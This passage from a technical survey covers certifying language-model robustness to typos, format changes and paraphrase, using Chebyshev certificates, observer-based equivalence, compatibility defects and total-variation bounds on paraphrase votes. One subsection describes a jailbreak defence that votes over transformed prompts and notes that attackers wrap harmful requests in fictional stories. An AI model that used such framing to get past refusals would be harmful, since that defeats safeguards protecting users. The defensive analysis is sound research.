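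$$\text{margin} > \mu + \frac{s}{\sqrt{\varphi}}.$$

For $\varphi = 0.1$, the margin must exceed the average reduction by about 3.2 standard deviations.

Random changes often push the scores in a consistent direction, which makes $\mu$ large. Zhou and colleagues estimate this push and subtract it from the scores, a step they call debiasing. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on classification tasks where random changes had lowered accuracy. The changes either affected only the format of the prompt or added typos, markup, or special characters that are invisible or easily confused with ordinary ones. The table gives the average share of examples with a certificate at $\varphi = 0.1$.

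| Model | Format changes | After debiasing | Typos, markup and characters | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The models labelled nearly all altered versions of the certified examples correctly, so the certificates are conservative. Debiasing lowered average accuracy on unaltered prompts by 1% to 16%.

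Each certificate allows up to 10% of the altered versions to fail. Direct sampling can establish the same limit with 95% confidence from 29 altered versions if none of them fails ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$). Zhou and colleagues' method is therefore most attractive when even 29 runs per prompt would take too much computation.

None of these changes rewords the prompt. Chebyshev's inequality would also hold for random paraphrases, but $\mu$ and $s$ would depend on the paraphraser. Rewording may shift the margin less predictably than a typo does, which would increase $s$ and leave fewer examples with a certificate.

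### Equivalence relative to an observer

In *GenOS*, Priami (2026) considers when one prompt can safely replace another in a system with several random steps. The main example is a system that writes software. It turns a prompt into a specification, generates code, tests it and decides whether to accept it.

Priami defines sameness by means of an observer, a function $h$ that records certain features of a result. Two results are equivalent if their records are identical:

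$$y \sim y' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad h(y) = h(y').$$

Like identity of meaning representations, this is always an equivalence relation. An observer that records more features may distinguish results that a simpler one does not. For a text classifier, the obvious observer of the output records only the label.

The inputs also need an equivalence relation, which again raises the difficulty of defining paraphrase. Priami suggests that two prompts could count as equivalent if the system's first step interprets them alike. But if the system misreads a valid paraphrase, then under this definition the paraphrase is a different request, and the misreading doesn't count as a failure. To test robustness to paraphrase, a developer would need a relation between prompts that doesn't depend on the system being tested.

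#### Compatible kernels and quotient classes

A kernel $K$ takes an input $x$ and returns a probability distribution $K(x)$ over outputs. A paraphraser is a kernel, and so is a language model that chooses its words at random. The equivalence relations sort the inputs and outputs into groups, called quotient classes. A kernel is compatible with these relations if equivalent inputs give every output class the same total probability:

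$$x \sim x' \;\Rightarrow\; K(x)(E) = K(x')(E) \quad \text{for every output class } E.$$

Two equivalent prompts may lead to different programs, as long as each class of programs is equally likely under both. The probability of each class of programs then depends only on the prompt's class. A canonical form is a special case in which the kernel returns one fixed output for each input class.

Priami proves that a sequence of compatible steps is compatible. So if every step of the system passes the test, equivalent prompts give the same probability to every final result the observer can distinguish.

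#### The compatibility defect

Real language models are unlikely to be exactly compatible, so Priami also measures how far a step falls short. Let $d$ be the total variation distance computed over classes instead of individual outputs. The compatibility defect of a step is the largest distance between the outputs for any two equivalent inputs:

$$\text{def}(K) = \sup_{x \sim x'} d\big(K(x), K(x')\big).$$

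The symbol $\sup$ means the maximum, or the value that the distances approach if there is no maximum. If the distributions entering a step are $d_0$ apart, those leaving it are at most $d_0 + \text{def}(K)$ apart. To prove this, Priami pairs draws from the two input distributions so that as many pairs as possible fall in the same class. These pairs contribute at most the defect, and the rest contribute at most $d_0$. For a sequence of $n$ steps, the defects add up:

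$$d_{\text{final}} \le d_0 + \text{def}(K_1) + \cdots + \text{def}(K_n).$$

If two equivalent prompts pass through three steps with defects of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the probability of any observable result can differ by at most 6 percentage points.

Koomullil's rule for combining steps concerns the size of a disturbance instead of probabilities. Suppose step $j$ can magnify a disturbance by a factor of up to $g_j$, and step $i$ can tolerate one of size $m_i$. The whole system tolerates an initial disturbance of

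$$\min_i \frac{m_i}{g_1 \cdots g_{i-1}}.$$

If the first step can triple a disturbance and the two steps tolerate 0.3 and 0.6 respectively, the system tolerates 0.2. Like the additive bound, this gives a worst-case guarantee only if each step's tolerance and the tripling limit hold for every relevant input.

#### The sorting audit

Priami illustrates the theory with six small programs meant to sort a list of numbers. One sorts in the wrong direction, another removes duplicates, and a third contains a programming error. The other three return the correct list, but one of them also rearranges the original list. Priami ran each program on all 121 lists of up to four numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1. The three correct programs are equivalent to an observer that records only the returned list, but an observer that also records the state of the original list can distinguish the one that rearranges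 it.

Three equivalent prompts request a sorted copy of a list, two in ordinary English and one in formal notation. All three lead to the same distribution over classes of program, and the system accepts the code 60% of the time for each. A fourth prompt has a 5% chance of producing a specification for rearranging the original list instead. Its distance from the first prompt is 0.05 for the specification, 0.0275 for the code and 0.005 for the final verdict. The code distance follows from the wrong specification, which raises the share of programs that rearrange the list from 15% to 70%, so $0.05 \times 0.55 = 0.0275$.

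Priami chose the audit's probabilities to illustrate the definitions and did not test a language model. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic but give no evidence about how close real models come to compatibility.

### When a vote over paraphrases cannot flip

Total variation distance also gives a condition for a worst-case certificate. Let $T(x)$ be a random paraphrase of $x$, and let a smoothed classifier label $x$ by a vote over many such paraphrases. Suppose that

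$$\mathrm{TV}\big(T(x), T(x')\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x \sim x'.$$

The proof for voting over randomly altered copies then applies with $\delta$ in place of $\Delta$. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ again standing for the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, the label cannot change if

$$p_A - p_B > 2\delta.$$

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves this condition for random noise added to vectors. The proof only compares two probability distributions, so it also applies to paraphrases.

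As an example, suppose one wording of the film review leads the paraphraser to produce sentence A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. Another wording leads to A 40% of the time, and to B and D 30% of the time each. The distance between them is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.3.$$

If no equivalent wording is further away than this, a vote between two labels is safe when the winner has more than 80% of the votes. Once $\delta$ reaches 0.5, even a unanimous vote is not enough.

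With a real paraphraser, the outputs for two wordings would probably overlap much less. A language model that rewords freely can produce a huge number of sentences, and two wordings of the same review may rarely produce the same one, so the distance would be close to 1. Making the paraphraser always return its most likely output doesn't solve the problem, because the distance between any two wordings is then either 0 or 1. A certificate would require the same output for every wording, as with a canonical form.

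Another option is to measure the distance over classes of paraphrases and use a classifier that gives every text in a class the same label. Larger classes make it easier to keep $\delta$ small, but they leave the classifier with less information. If each class contains all the texts with a given label, $\delta$ is the largest possible shift in the vote, so bounding it is as hard as the original problem.

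Blum and colleagues also prove a partial converse, which carries over to paraphrases for the same reason. If the distance between $T(x)$ and $T(x')$ is greater than $\delta$, there is a classifier for which the winner leads by more than $\delta$ at $x$ but only ties at $x'$. So when the distance is large, no proof can work for every classifier, and a proof for a particular classifier would have to use some property of it, such as evidence that it treats certain groups of paraphrases alike.

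#### Existing defences that vote over paraphrases

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses a vote of this kind to protect chatbots. A language model transforms each prompt in several ways chosen at random from seven, including paraphrasing, summarising, translating and correcting the spelling. The chatbot answers each version, and a judge marks each answer as a refusal or not. The system then returns one of the answers from the majority. Summarising can help by removing a fictional story that an attacker has wrapped around a harmful request.

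Ji and colleagues report better protection than earlier defences against three types of jailbreak, but the evidence is experimental. The method has no proven limit $\delta$ on how much the transformed prompts can change when an attacker rewords the original. A small limit would be hard to prove because a trained network chooses the mixture of transformations for each prompt, so a new wording can change both the choice of transformations and their results. Some transformations also distort harmless requests. In one example, changing the verbs to the past tense turned an instruction to write a film review into a statement that begins with "Wrote".

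The vote over synonyms by Ye and colleagues does have a proven limit, but it covers only word substitutions.

### Why tests on pairs cannot establish δ

Measuring the distance for many random pairs of equivalent texts can limit how often the distance is large, but it can't show that $\delta$ is small. Suppose 300 random pairs from one source all have a distance of at most 0.1, and ignore any error in measuring each distance. The Clopper–Pearson bound then gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of pairs from that source have a larger distance. But the distance could be 1 for some of those pairs, and an attacker can look for one. Testing more pairs lowers the 1% bound, but never to zero, and gives no information about wordings that the source never produces.

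Priami's theorem about sampling has the same limitation. It gives the number of times $N$ that a tester must run the model on each text to estimate the distances for $M$ chosen pairs, all to within $\tau$:

$$N \ge \frac{m^2}{2\tau^2} \ln \frac{4mM}{\alpha}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of output classes and $\alpha$ is the probability that at least one estimate is too far off. With two classes, 100 pairs, $\tau = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the theorem requires about 7,750 runs per text. The tester then has a reliable upper limit on the largest distance among those 100 pairs.

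Priami proposes replacing the compatibility defect in the additive bound with such a limit. But the defect is a maximum over all equivalent pairs, including untested ones, so the certificate is justified only for the tested pairs. Extending it to the others requires a proof about how the model responds to new wordings.
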